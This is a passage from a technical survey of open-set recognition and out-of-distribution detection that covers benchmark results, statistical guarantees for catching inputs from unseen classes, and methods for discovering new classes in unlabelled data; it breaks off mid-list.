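Wang and colleagues report that the relationship reverses on large data sets, where more accurate models are worse at detecting unknown inputs. Their large-scale experiments cover one network, ResNet-50, trained in a few ways. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, compared 54 ImageNet models and found that AUROC generally rose with accuracy. Above an accuracy of about 75%, models with similar accuracy differed more in AUROC, and their pretraining data had a larger effect. Because this study covers more models, it is more believable that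 the link weakens than that it reverses.

Wang and colleagues also ran methods from open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection on each other's tests. Methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. The most stable scores were the maximum logit and the *energy score*, which combines all the logits but depends mainly on the largest.

The best training method on small data sets was *outlier exposure*, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of sample images of unknown classes. It raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.963. On four larger benchmarks, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.841 with ordinary training to 0.808 when the sample images were pictures of places, and to 0.711 when they were general web photographs. Wang and colleagues found that the method works when the sample images lie close to the test images in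 the network's embedding space. They often do on small benchmarks, but an operator who doesn't know what the unknown inputs will look like can't choose sample images to match them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much current testing uses OpenOOD, a shared benchmark with a public leaderboard. Its four sets of known classes are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and versions of ImageNet with 200 and 1,000 classes. Each is paired with "near" and "far" unknown images, grouped by how closely they resemble the known data. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), the near images for ImageNet come from the hard SSB split and from NINCO, a collection checked to exclude known objects. The far images include photographs of plants from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

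OpenOOD papers usually report FPR95 beside AUROC. FPR95 is the rate of one error (misses or false alarms, depending on the paper) when the rate of the other is 5%. For one of OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an average FPR95 of 54.8% on near images and 35.4% on far ones for the maximum softmax probability, and 63.5% and 33.1% for OpenMax. More distant unknowns are not always easy to detect. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme" unknowns, such as handwritten digits for an ImageNet classifier, and reports that some detectors still perform poorly on them.

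The best recent results are much better. For classifiers of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports lowest error rates of 33.1% on the hard SSB split and 30.0% on the easy one, with AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.921. These are the best of many combinations, picked after the test, so an operator who had to choose a detector in advance would probably do worse. Other error rates on the hard split are as high as 73.1%.

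Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark. A photograph labeled with a hidden class may also show an object from a known class, and then "known" is a defensible answer. The NINCO paper sampled 400 images from each of several popular test sets and removed every image showing a known ImageNet class. This left only 208 images from the hard SSB split and 151 from the easy one. On these cleaned samples, the lowest error rate falls from 33.1% to 24.0% for the hard split and from 30.0% to 7.3% for the easy one. The samples are small, but cleaning them restores the difference in difficulty that the two splits were meant to have.

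### Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate

Li and colleagues measured typical rather than best performance. They took 14 pretrained classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and set each one's cut-off to accept 95% of known images, a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tested three collections of unknown images: textures, iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet photographs from outside the 1,000 classes. On average, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of unknown images, and the maximum logit and the energy score each missed more than 60%.

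Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring rule will not fix this, because the scores do not measure whether an image contains something new, which is what the operator needs to know. A low softmax probability means that the network has spread its probability across several known labels. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse can cause that without containing anything new. When they used the scores to separate known images that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Novel images can also get high scores, and the networks they tested gave striped textures as much confidence as known images.

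Distance-based scores also fail when the network hasn't learned to separate a new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and lorries, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The embeddings of dogs lay almost on top of those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5.

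To see how much evidence of novelty the embeddings contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of both known and unknown images. Real detectors don't have labels for unknown images. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below perfect. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in treating this shortfall as an error that no method can remove. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but directions that helped with one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others.

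The average of 66.5% is compatible with the much lower error rates in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* because it covers simple scores across many models, while the lower rates are the best results for each test. The lowest of these on ImageNet-OOD is 18.8%, so good rejection of these images is possible, but an operator can't count on it from a standard model with a standard score.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions, and maps images and text to embeddings in the same space. To use it as a classifier, an operator supplies a list of class names, and the model chooses the name whose embedding is closest to that of the image. The operator can list any names, but any class left off the list is still an unknown class.

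Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested and rejected this idea. The models still label objects from a finite list of names, and they often gave a listed name to an object outside the list. Cut-offs that kept most of the correct answers also let through many wrong ones, and stricter cut-offs lost many correct answers. Adding more names to the list made both ordinary classification and rejection worse.

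A common remedy is to add *negative texts*, which describe things outside the known classes. If an image matches these better than the known names, the classifier rejects it. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a CLIP model with this method on OpenOOD:

| Known classes | Unknown images | Error rate with the other error at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Hard SSB split (near) | 70.0% | 0.802 |
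| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | NINCO (near) | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Textures (far) | 18.2% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 37.3% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 0.0% | 1.000 |

The error rate is 70%, although the corresponding AUROC of 0.802 looks fair. The model separates digits from photographs perfectly but has great difficulty with new classes that resemble known ones. On the hard SSB split, it does much worse than the best detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The comparison is rough because the two papers test different models, but it provides no evidence that pretraining on captions solves the problem.

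### Is a hidden class still unknown after pretraining?

Benchmarks leave some classes out of the labelled training data, but a network's pretraining data may already have included them. One of the Oxford team's ImageNet models, a vision transformer, did not fit the trend between accuracy and AUROC, and the team noticed that its pretraining had included the hidden classes. ImageNet also contains some of the classes in the bird, car and aircraft tests, so the team pretrained its networks for those tests on pictures of places instead.

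Li and colleagues saw the same effect among their 54 models. The hidden classes in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC than the others but almost the same ordinary accuracy. This suggests that seeing the hidden classes during pretraining may help, but ImageNet-21K also has more images and more varied classes, which could improve rejection even if it didn't contain the hidden classes.

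Two experiments tested the effect of exposure to the unknown classes by removing them from the pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) pretrained one network on all of ImageNet and another without the classes that later served as unknown in a set of office objects. The results differed only marginally, though the task was discovery and not rejection. *OpenPatch* (2023) ran a similar test on three-dimensional objects and removed related classes too. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the fall to the smaller amount of training data. Exposure to the unknown classes may therefore matter less than the jump in the 54 models suggests, but neither experiment involved pretraining on the scale of CLIP's.

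Web-scale data make the problem harder to avoid. CLIP-like models learn from collections such as LAION-400M, which has hundreds of millions of captioned images. The usual test classes are common objects that almost certainly appear in them. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this "information leakage" and warns that it can distort results in both directions. A model may assign an unknown object to a known class because of something it learned earlier. A method with negative texts may instead name the unknown object, which means it has recognised something familiar rather than detected something new.

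A caption that names an object trains a model in much the same way as a label. For CLIP, a hidden class is therefore usually one that appeared in the pretraining data but that the operator left off the list. A good score means that the model can detect when no listed name fits, but it doesn't show how the model would treat an object absent from its training images and captions. Testing that would require classes that first appeared after the pretraining data were collected, such as COVID-19 for a model trained on lung scans from 2018.

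## Can any method guarantee that it catches inputs from new classes?

A benchmark score covers only the classes that researchers chose to hide, so an operator can't use it to predict how many inputs from other new classes the detector will miss. In 2018, Liu and colleagues therefore set a stricter task called *open category detection*, in which the detector must catch at least a certain percentage of inputs from classes absent from its training data. The user sets this percentage in advance, for example at 95%. The team knew of no earlier algorithm that could guarantee such a rate under general conditions.

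A detector can guarantee that it misses no inputs from new classes by rejecting every input. It is harder to limit misses while keeping the false-alarm rate tolerable.

### Guarantees on false alarms

An operator can limit the false-alarm rate with known-class data alone. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a test that does this for any novelty score. The operator sets aside n known-class inputs that played no part in training. For each new input, the test counts how many of the n have a novelty score at least as high. If that number is k, the input's *conformal p-value* is

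p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

A new input from the known classes is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that its p-value is 5% or less is at most 5%. Rejecting only inputs with p-values that low therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however poor the novelty score is.

In the satellite example, the twenty known events could serve as the set-aside inputs. The most novel of them is the large wildfire, at a distance of 3.2. All four new events are farther away, so k is 0, p is 1/21 (4.8%), and the test rejects them. But the flickering weapon, whose embedding matches that of a typical missile launch, gets a p-value of 21/21, and the test accepts it. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only inputs from known classes. A test that rejected 5% of inputs at random would satisfy the same guarantee but would miss 95% of unknown inputs.

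Even the limit on false alarms is an average over the sets of inputs that the operator might have set aside. With an unlucky set, the false-alarm rate can stay above 5% for as long as the operator uses it. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that keep the rate within the limit for, say, 90% of possible sets, though this stricter guarantee can increase the number of misses. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

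Combining p-values to test whether a batch contains any inputs from new classes is riskier, because the p-values all depend on the same set-aside inputs. Fisher's method, a common way to combine them, assumes that they are independent. When the batch is three times as large as the set-aside sample, the method's false-alarm rate is about 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

### Can known examples limit misses?

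To limit misses, a method needs some information about unknown inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) examined what a method can achieve when it trains only on known classes. Fang, Li and colleagues extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection *learnable* if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers can reach. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

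Without restrictions on those combinations, detection is not learnable. One obstacle is overlap, since no classifier can separate a known and an unknown input that look identical. Even without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result doesn't guarantee that a practical number of training examples would be enough. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

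An earlier conjecture was that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists and the family of classifiers is simple enough for ordinary learning. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a very simple family, in which each classifier accepts every point on a line segment except one. Any finite set of known examples leaves infinitely many candidates for the missing point, and the unknown inputs may all lie at that point.

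Let α be the *contamination rate*, the fraction of incoming data that comes from unknown classes. Their general result is that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) if the operator knows only that known and unknown inputs do not overlap. When α = 0.1, this means no method can guarantee an error below 9%, which is hardly better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

Stronger assumptions give better results. Garov and Chaudhuri ask separately whether a method can reach any chosen accuracy with enough known examples and whether the operator can calculate in advance how many are enough.

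| Assumption | Any accuracy with enough examples? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a given distance apart | Yes | Only if the known region has a size limit |
| They do not overlap, and the density of either group changes gradually, within a given limit | Yes | Only if the known region has a size limit |
| They do not overlap, and the known region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
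| As in the row above, and known inputs do not pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The method for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and rejects every input outside the balls. If unknown inputs always lie more than a distance τ from known ones, none can fall inside a ball, so the miss rate is zero with any number of training examples. The false-alarm rate falls as more examples are added, because the balls cover more of the known region.

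This guarantee depends on a correct value of τ, which can't be determined from known-class data. If τ is too large, unknown inputs fall inside the balls. If τ is very small, the operator needs far more examples, because halving the radius in ten dimensions multiplies the number of balls needed by about 1,000. No positive τ works when a network gives unknown inputs the same embeddings as known ones, as nearly happened with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

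### Recovering the scores of unknown inputs

Liu and colleagues replace the assumption about distance with more data. Besides a clean sample of known-class inputs, their method uses an unlabelled mixed sample, in which a fraction α comes from unknown classes. The operator must know α or an upper bound on it. In the team's insect survey, the mixed sample would be a fresh catch from the river, and a scientist might know from experience roughly what share of it belongs to new species.

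The method scores every input in both samples with the same novelty detector. For a cut-off u, let F₀(u) be the share of known-class inputs that score u or lower, Fₘ(u) the share of the mixture, and Fₐ(u) the share of unknown-class inputs. A detector that rejects scores above u misses exactly the unknown inputs at or below it, so Fₐ(u) is the miss rate. The mixture consists of the two groups in known proportions:

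Fₘ(u) = (1 − α) F₀(u) + α Fₐ(u)

Rearranging gives the miss rate in terms of quantities that the operator can measure:

Fₐ(u) = [Fₘ(u) − (1 − α) F₀(u)] / α

For example, suppose α is 0.1, and a cut-off of 3 lies above 95% of the clean scores and 86% of the mixed ones. The estimated miss rate is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean scores above the cut-off, which is also 5%.

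The algorithm repeats this calculation for every score in the two samples. It then picks the highest cut-off with an estimated miss rate of at most q, the operator's target. This cut-off is the q-quantile of the unknown-class scores. A lower cut-off would also meet the target but cause more false alarms.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The formula's weak point is that dividing by α magnifies sampling error. If sampling error had raised the mixed share in the example from 86% to 87%, the estimated miss rate would have been 15% instead of 5%. With α = 0.01, the same one-point error would shift the estimate by 100 points.

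The sample-size theorem allows for this error. Suppose each sample contains n independent inputs and

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen cut-off has a miss rate of at most q + ε. The proof uses an inequality that limits how far a measured curve such as F₀ can differ from the true one at any point. To keep the error in Fₐ within ε, both measured curves must be accurate to within εα/(2 − α). The formula gives the sample size at which this happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

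For a detection rate of 95%, an operator could set q = 0.01 and ε = 0.04. With 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05, the theorem gives these figures:

| Contamination rate α | Accuracy needed in each curve | Inputs needed in each sample | Unknown-class inputs in the mixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 percentage points | 12,300 | 6,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 percentage points | 493,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 percentage points | 54 million | 540,000 |
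| 0.001 | 0.0020 percentage points | 5.5 billion | 5.5 million |

When unknown inputs become ten times rarer, the method needs about a hundred times as much data. It needs most of this data because the unknown inputs aren't labelled. If they were, about 1,150 of them would be enough to get the same accuracy from the same inequality, whatever the value of α.

These sample sizes are sufficient for the guarantee, but much smaller samples can work in practice. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where each input was a list of nine random numbers and unknown inputs had three or four of them shifted upwards. With α = 0.1, 10,000 inputs per sample and a target of 98%, the method detected an average of 97.5% of unknown inputs over 100 runs. The theorem would have required about 862,000 inputs per sample to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of those runs reached. But with α = 0.01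 and only 100 inputs per sample, the mixed sample held about one unknown input, and average detection fell to 71%.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) also worked out how to divide a fixed total between the two samples in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*. An almost even split is best when unknown inputs are rare, and the mixed sample should get a larger share as they become more common. The cut-off remains valid if α later changes, provided the unknown inputs are of the same kinds in the same proportions, so an operator may also be able to enrich the mixed sample with unknown inputs.

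### False alarms on real data

The theorem guarantees detection with any novelty detector, but a poor detector causes many false alarms. Suppose half of all unknown inputs get scores distributed exactly like those of known inputs. To miss at most 5% of unknown inputs overall, the detector can miss at most 10% of this half. Because the scores have the same distribution, it can also accept at most 10% of known inputs, so the false-alarm rate is at least 90%.

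In 2018 the team tested the method on six small data sets from the public UCI archive, treating some classes in each as unknown. The novelty scores came from Isolation Forest, which gives high scores to inputs that a few random splits of the data can isolate. With a detection target of 95%, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data set and α. The rates were higher on two image data sets.

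The detection rate was very close to 95% on the three UCI sets that the team identified as having the most data. One of them, Shuttle, had 5,000 inputs per sample. For that sample size and α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a detection rate of only about 55%, so the operator could not have relied on the good result beforehand.

When the team repeated the UCI tests for the 2022 paper, with somewhat different samples, false-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. This wider range is a better guide to the risk an operator might face. Isolation Forest did very badly on Covertype, a dataset for classifying patches of forest, and knowing the true α did not help.

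### Where the value of α comes from

The guarantee still holds if the operator overestimates α, as long as unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. In the earlier example, an operator who used 0.11 instead of 0.1 would calculate a miss rate of 13% at a cut-off of 3, although the true rate is 5%. The algorithm would then choose a lower cut-off, which catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more known ones. An underestimate is more dangerous. With 0.09, the calculated miss rate would be −5%, so the algorithm might raise the cut-off and miss more unknown inputs.

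Slightly overestimating α can raise the false-alarm rate substantially. In the 2018 tests, where the true α was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, adding between 0.002 and 0.01 to it raised detection by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points. In the 2022 tests, the largest increase in the false-alarm rate was 24.6 points.

The two samples alone can't determine α. If half of the unknown inputs score exactly like known ones, the scores look the same as if unknown inputs were half as common and all scored high. The data can therefore support a lower bound on α, but they can't rule out a higher value without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, for most kinds of data, no method can calculate a useful upper bound that holds for all distributions.

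They tested nine ways to estimate α anyway. With enough data, several came close to the true value, and the resulting cut-offs worked well on most of the UCI sets. One estimator, SPY, consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms, while two others tended to underestimate it. Such an estimate may be good enough for a survey, but the theorem requires an upper bound on α, which has to come from someone who knows the subject.

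### Adversaries and classes that appear later

Liu and colleagues warn that their guarantee is not appropriate when someone is trying to evade the detector. The theorem assumes that future unknown inputs come from the same fixed distribution as those in the mixed sample. An adversary can choose inputs after the operator has set the cut-off, and those inputs may not follow that distribution.

Suppose the unknown events in a satellite's mixed sample are all gas flares, and the chosen cut-off catches 95% of them. If a state then designs a missile whose heat signature resembles a wildfire, the detector might miss every launch. This would not contradict the theorem, which covers only events like the flares. More data like the original sample would not help. The team says that such settings need a different kind of safety guarantee, but does not propose one.

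The same limit applies without an adversary. If a species reaches the river after the scientists collect their mixed sample, the guarantee does not cover it unless its scores resemble those of earlier unknown species. The method therefore covers unlabelled classes already present in the data, but not classes that appear later.

When a single missed input could be a serious threat, the team sees few options besides collecting more data or accepting more false alarms. Both are burdensome when threats are rare.

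### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond the Simplex* (2026) bounds the probability of a miss by assuming that the embeddings of unknown inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to lie close to that of any known class, so the bound falls exponentially as dimensions are added. Consistent with this, in a simulation with four known classes and eight or more dimensions, the detector accepted none of 5,000 random unknown inputs.

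Real unknown classes are rarely so evenly spread, and the bound is weakest as evidence about classes that resemble a known one. The paper also gives an example with only 30 inputs, in which allowing for sampling error raises the cut-off to its maximum, making it uninformative.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, assume less about what new classes look like but make a strong assumption about when they occur. They treat all inputs, old and new, as draws from one population that may contain infinitely many classes, so an unknown class is one that has not come up yet. Their classifier returns a set of possible labels for each input, which may include a "joker" that stands for any class not yet seen.

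To decide whether it can leave the joker out, the method uses an idea from Alan Turing and I. J. Good: if many classes have appeared exactly once, more new ones are probably on the way. With n labelled inputs and M₁ classes seen exactly once, the simplest p-value for "this input belongs to a new class" is

(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

If this value is no higher than the operator's limit, there is enough evidence to leave the joker out. A refined version also compares the input's features with those of the classes seen once.

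The guarantee limits how often, among all inputs, the test wrongly rules out a new class. It does not limit how often this happens among inputs from new classes. Suppose 999 labelled events include eight classes seen exactly once. The p-value is 9/1,000, or 0.9%, so an operator with a limit of 1% could leave out the joker for every input. The classifier would then miss every input from a new class, and the guarantee could still hold because such inputs are so rare. If 2% of inputs came from new classes, a 1% limit would allow the test to miss half of them.

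The method corrects a fault in ordinary conformal classifiers, which can only return labels they have seen. In one of the paper's examples, half of all new inputs belong to unseen classes, so an ordinary classifier with a nominal coverage of 90% includes the right label at most 50% of the time. Adding the joker restores coverage to 90%. But the proof requires that the order of the inputs carries no information, and a class that starts to appear only after training violates that condition.

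## How do algorithms group unlabelled inputs into new classes?

An open-set classifier labels every input it rejects "unknown". The most direct way to sort these inputs is to learn from the known classes how to tell whether two inputs belong to the same class, and then to cluster the rejected inputs by that standard. Shu, Xu and Liu (2018) built such a system in *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-World Classification*. They knew of no earlier open-set classifier that could find the classes among the inputs it rejected.

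### Clustering the rejected pool

The system has three networks that share one feature extractor. The first computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each known class, instead of a softmax, and rejects an input if no class passes its cut-off. The second, a *pair network*, estimates whether two inputs belong to the same class. It trains on pairs from the known classes, half from the same class and half from different classes. The third compresses and rebuilds inputs, including unlabelled ones, which keeps the shared features from fitting the known classes too closely.

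The pair network's output then serves as the distance for *hierarchical clustering*, which starts with each rejected input in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Shu and colleagues define the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Merging stops when the distance between the two closest groups reaches a cut-off. They choose the cut-off by clustering a few known classes they set aside, where the correct number of groups is known.

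In the satellite example, the rejected pool holds the four new events and the large wildfire. When ordinary distance replaces the learned distance, events 1 and 2 merge first, at 0.5. Event 3 joins them at 1.1 and event 4 at 2.5. The wildfire would join only at 10.6, so any cut-off between 2.6 and 10.6 leaves two groups, the new class and a false new class containing only the wildfire.

Shu and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, with four hidden classes, and on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, with ten. When the pool held all the hidden-class characters and no others, the system found five groups on MNIST and ten on EMNIST. With the pools its own classifier produced, it found six and 14. On EMNIST, the classifier had flagged only 47% of the hidden-class characters as unknown, and about a third of the pool came from known classes. Shu and colleagues regard the counts as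 close to the truth, but an operator would still have had to examine four surplus classes on EMNIST.

The pair network was much less accurate on new classes than on known ones. On EMNIST, it correctly classified 96.5% of pairs from known classes and 81.0% of pairs from new ones. On MNIST, where it had only six known classes to learn from, the figures were 99.4% and 70.0%.

Hierarchical clustering with the pair network was also better at estimating the number of groups than at assigning inputs to them. Shu and colleagues compared it with *k-means*, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. K-means on the embeddings, using the number of groups found with the pair network, matched the true classes better than hierarchical clustering did on both data sets.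 They therefore recommend using hierarchical clustering to estimate the number of groups and k-means to assign the inputs.

### Why known classes help

A discovery method learns from labelled classes which differences matter and how fine its groups should be. In an example from Shu and colleagues, someone who has learned several breeds of dog will put two unfamiliar breeds into separate groups, while someone who has learned only "dog", "chicken", "pig", "cow" and "sheep" will put both breeds into one.

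Training on known classes also helps the network detect useful parts of an image. Vaze and colleagues found that after training on cars, parts of their network responded to windscreens, headlights and wheel arches, and after training on birds, to beaks, heads and bellies. New car models and bird species have these parts too. This benefit shrinks when the known and new classes have little in common, and one of the main assumptions behind discovery is that they are similar enough for it to work.

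Shu and colleagues group the inputs only after training the network, so the groups have no effect on it. If the network gives two new classes the same embeddings, no clustering of the pool can separate them. Most later methods instead train on the labelled and unlabelled data together. They sort the unlabelled inputs into provisional groups, train the network using these groups as labels, called *pseudo-labels*, and then sort again. This lets the features adapt to the new classes, but a wrong pseudo-label trains the network to repeat the mistake. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain pseudo-labels and limit the effect of wrong ones.

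### Deep transfer clustering

An early method by Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained one network on the known classes to predict whether two inputs belong to the same class, then used its predictions as pseudo-labels to train a second network that grouped the unlabelled inputs. *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) removed the need for the first network by taking the training signal from the groups themselves.

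Their method first trains a feature extractor on the known classes. It then computes embeddings for the unlabelled inputs, shortens each to as many numbers as there are new classes, and runs k-means to get a starting centre for each group. From then on, each input has a probability of belonging to each group. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability of group k is proportional to

1 / (1 + d_k²)

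where d_k is the distance from the input to the group's centre.

Moving the embeddings straight towards their nearest centres would collapse them onto the centres before the groups had had time to improve. The method instead computes a slightly more confident target for each input and trains the network and the centres to approach it. If p_k is the current probability of group k, the target is proportional to

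p_k² / s_k

where s_k is the sum of the group's probabilities over all inputs. Squaring sharpens the prediction, and dividing by s_k stops large groups from absorbing everything.

Suppose an input lies at a distance of 1 from centre A and 2 from centre B. Its probabilities of belonging to groups A and B are 71% and 29%. If the groups are the same size, the target probability for A is 86%. If A is twice as large as B, the target is 76%. After each pass through the data, the method computes new targets from the new probabilities.

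Another term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its cropped or mirrored copy. This *consistency* term greatly improved the groups on CIFAR-10 but slightly harmed them on CIFAR-100. Some remaining mistakes on CIFAR-10 came from pose and background. For example, the method grouped some horses' heads with dogs, and some lorries parked beside the sea with ships.

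### Rank statistics

Deep transfer clustering learns its first features from labelled classes alone, so those features may fit the labelled classes too closely. It then trains only on unlabelled inputs, which can make the network forget the known classes. *Automatically Discovering and Learning New Visual Categories with Ranking Statistics* (Han, Rebuffi and Ehrhardt, 2020) addressed both problems.

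One method first trains a network on a task that needs no labels. It rotates each image, labelled or not, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to predict the angle. The method then uses the labels to adjust only the last layers. Finally, it trains the network on known and new classes together, with one classifier head for the known classes and another for the new ones.

For the new classes, the pseudo-labels apply to pairs of images. Two images count as members of the same class if the largest entries of their embeddings are in the same positions. Suppose the rule compares the top three entries of these two embeddings:

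| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | **2.0** | 0.3 | **1.5** | 0.0 | **0.9** |
| Image B | 0.4 | **1.2** | 0.1 | **2.6** | 0.2 | **1.1** |

Features 2, 4 and 6 are the three strongest in both images, so the pair gets the pseudo-label 1, meaning "same class". Their order does not matter. If feature 1 had been 1.3 in image B, it would have displaced feature 6, and the pair would have got a 0.

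The head for new classes gives each image a probability for each group. The chance that two images belong to the same group is found by multiplying their probabilities for each group and adding the products. With probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The loss for the pair is −log 0.74, or 0.30, if its pseudo-label is 1, and −log 0.26, or 1.35, if it is 0. Training lowers the loss by moving the two images' probabilities closer together if the pseudo-label is 1 and further apart if it is 0.

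*AutoNovel* (Han, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the paper, compares the top five features. It explains that this should work better than an ordinary distance because small entries are mostly noise and distances between points tend to become nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces. In its tests, pseudo-labels from rank statistics did better than those from cosine similarity, nearest neighbours or k-means.

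The evidence for the label-free first stage is more mixed. Removing it lowered clustering accuracy by 22 percentage points on SVHN but by only one on CIFAR-10. The stage brought no obvious gain on ImageNet, where the algorithm had 882 labelled classes to learn from.

### UNO and balanced pseudo-labels

By 2021, a typical discovery method used one loss for labelled images, another for pairs of unlabelled images and a third for consistency, and researchers had to choose how to weight them. Known and new classes also had separate output heads, so nothing in training taught the network to tell the two groups apart. Fini, Sangineto and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems with a single loss in *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery*, which introduced the method known as UNO.

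UNO applies one softmax to the logits for known and new classes together. The training target is the true label for a labelled image and a pseudo-label covering only the new classes for an unlabelled image. The network trains on both kinds of image in the same way. When Fini and colleagues removed the joint softmax, accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% to 48.5% in a test where the network classified images among all ten classes.

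To get pseudo-labels, UNO makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It uses the network's grouping of each copy as the target for the other, so the main loss trains the network to group both copies consistently.

Using raw predictions as targets would invite *collapse*. If the network put every image in the same group, each prediction would match its target perfectly and training would have nothing left to correct. UNO therefore adjusts the predictions in each batch of images so that every new class receives the same total. It does this with the *Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm*, which alternates between two steps:

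1. Rescale the scores for each group so that all the groups have equal totals.
2. Rescale the scores for each image so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a batch has four images and two groups, and the network scores group A higher for every image. The table shows the share of each image assigned to group A.

| Image | Before | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 73% |
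| 2 | 80% | 57% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 41% |
| 4 | 60% | 33% | 31% |
| Total in group A | 3.00 | 2.09 | 2.00 |

Images 3 and 4, which had the lowest percentages for A, now have higher percentages for B than for A. The algorithm keeps the images in the same order and moves only the cutoff between the groups. Fini and colleagues also use three rounds. They keep the resulting percentages as targets instead of rounding them to a single group, because this worked better.

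The balancing prevents collapse by treating the new classes as equally common. If three of the four images really belonged to group A, the algorithm would still push one of them towards B. UNO also requires the number of new classes in advance.

*Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) still uses the technique and gives the same reason for avoiding raw predictions. It takes its pseudo-labels from three rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp.

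### Semi-supervised k-means

UNO and rank statistics assume that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class. When Vaze and colleagues adapted both methods to unlabelled data that mixed known and new classes, the classifier heads overfitted to the known classes. To avoid this, the team removed the classifier head from their own method and clustered the embeddings directly. On most of the data sets, the adapted methods labelled known-class images better than the team's method did, but grouped new-class images much worse.

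This requires embeddings that already form compact groups. Vaze and colleagues start from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, which had trained on ImageNet without labels. They then train its last layers by *contrastive learning*, which pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of an image and pushes apart those of different images. For copies with embeddings z and z′, the loss is

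−log [exp(z · z′ / T) / Σₙ exp(z · zₙ / T)]

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the second copy, and T is a constant. The loss is low when z is much more similar to z′ than to anything else. A second version of the loss treats images with the same label as if they were copies of one image. It has a weight of 35% in the total, so the labels guide the embeddings without dominating them.

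The grouping step is k-means with one change, which is that labelled inputs can't leave their class:

1. Place a centre at the average of each known class.
2. Pick a starting centre for each new class from among the unlabelled inputs, with a preference for inputs far from the existing centres.
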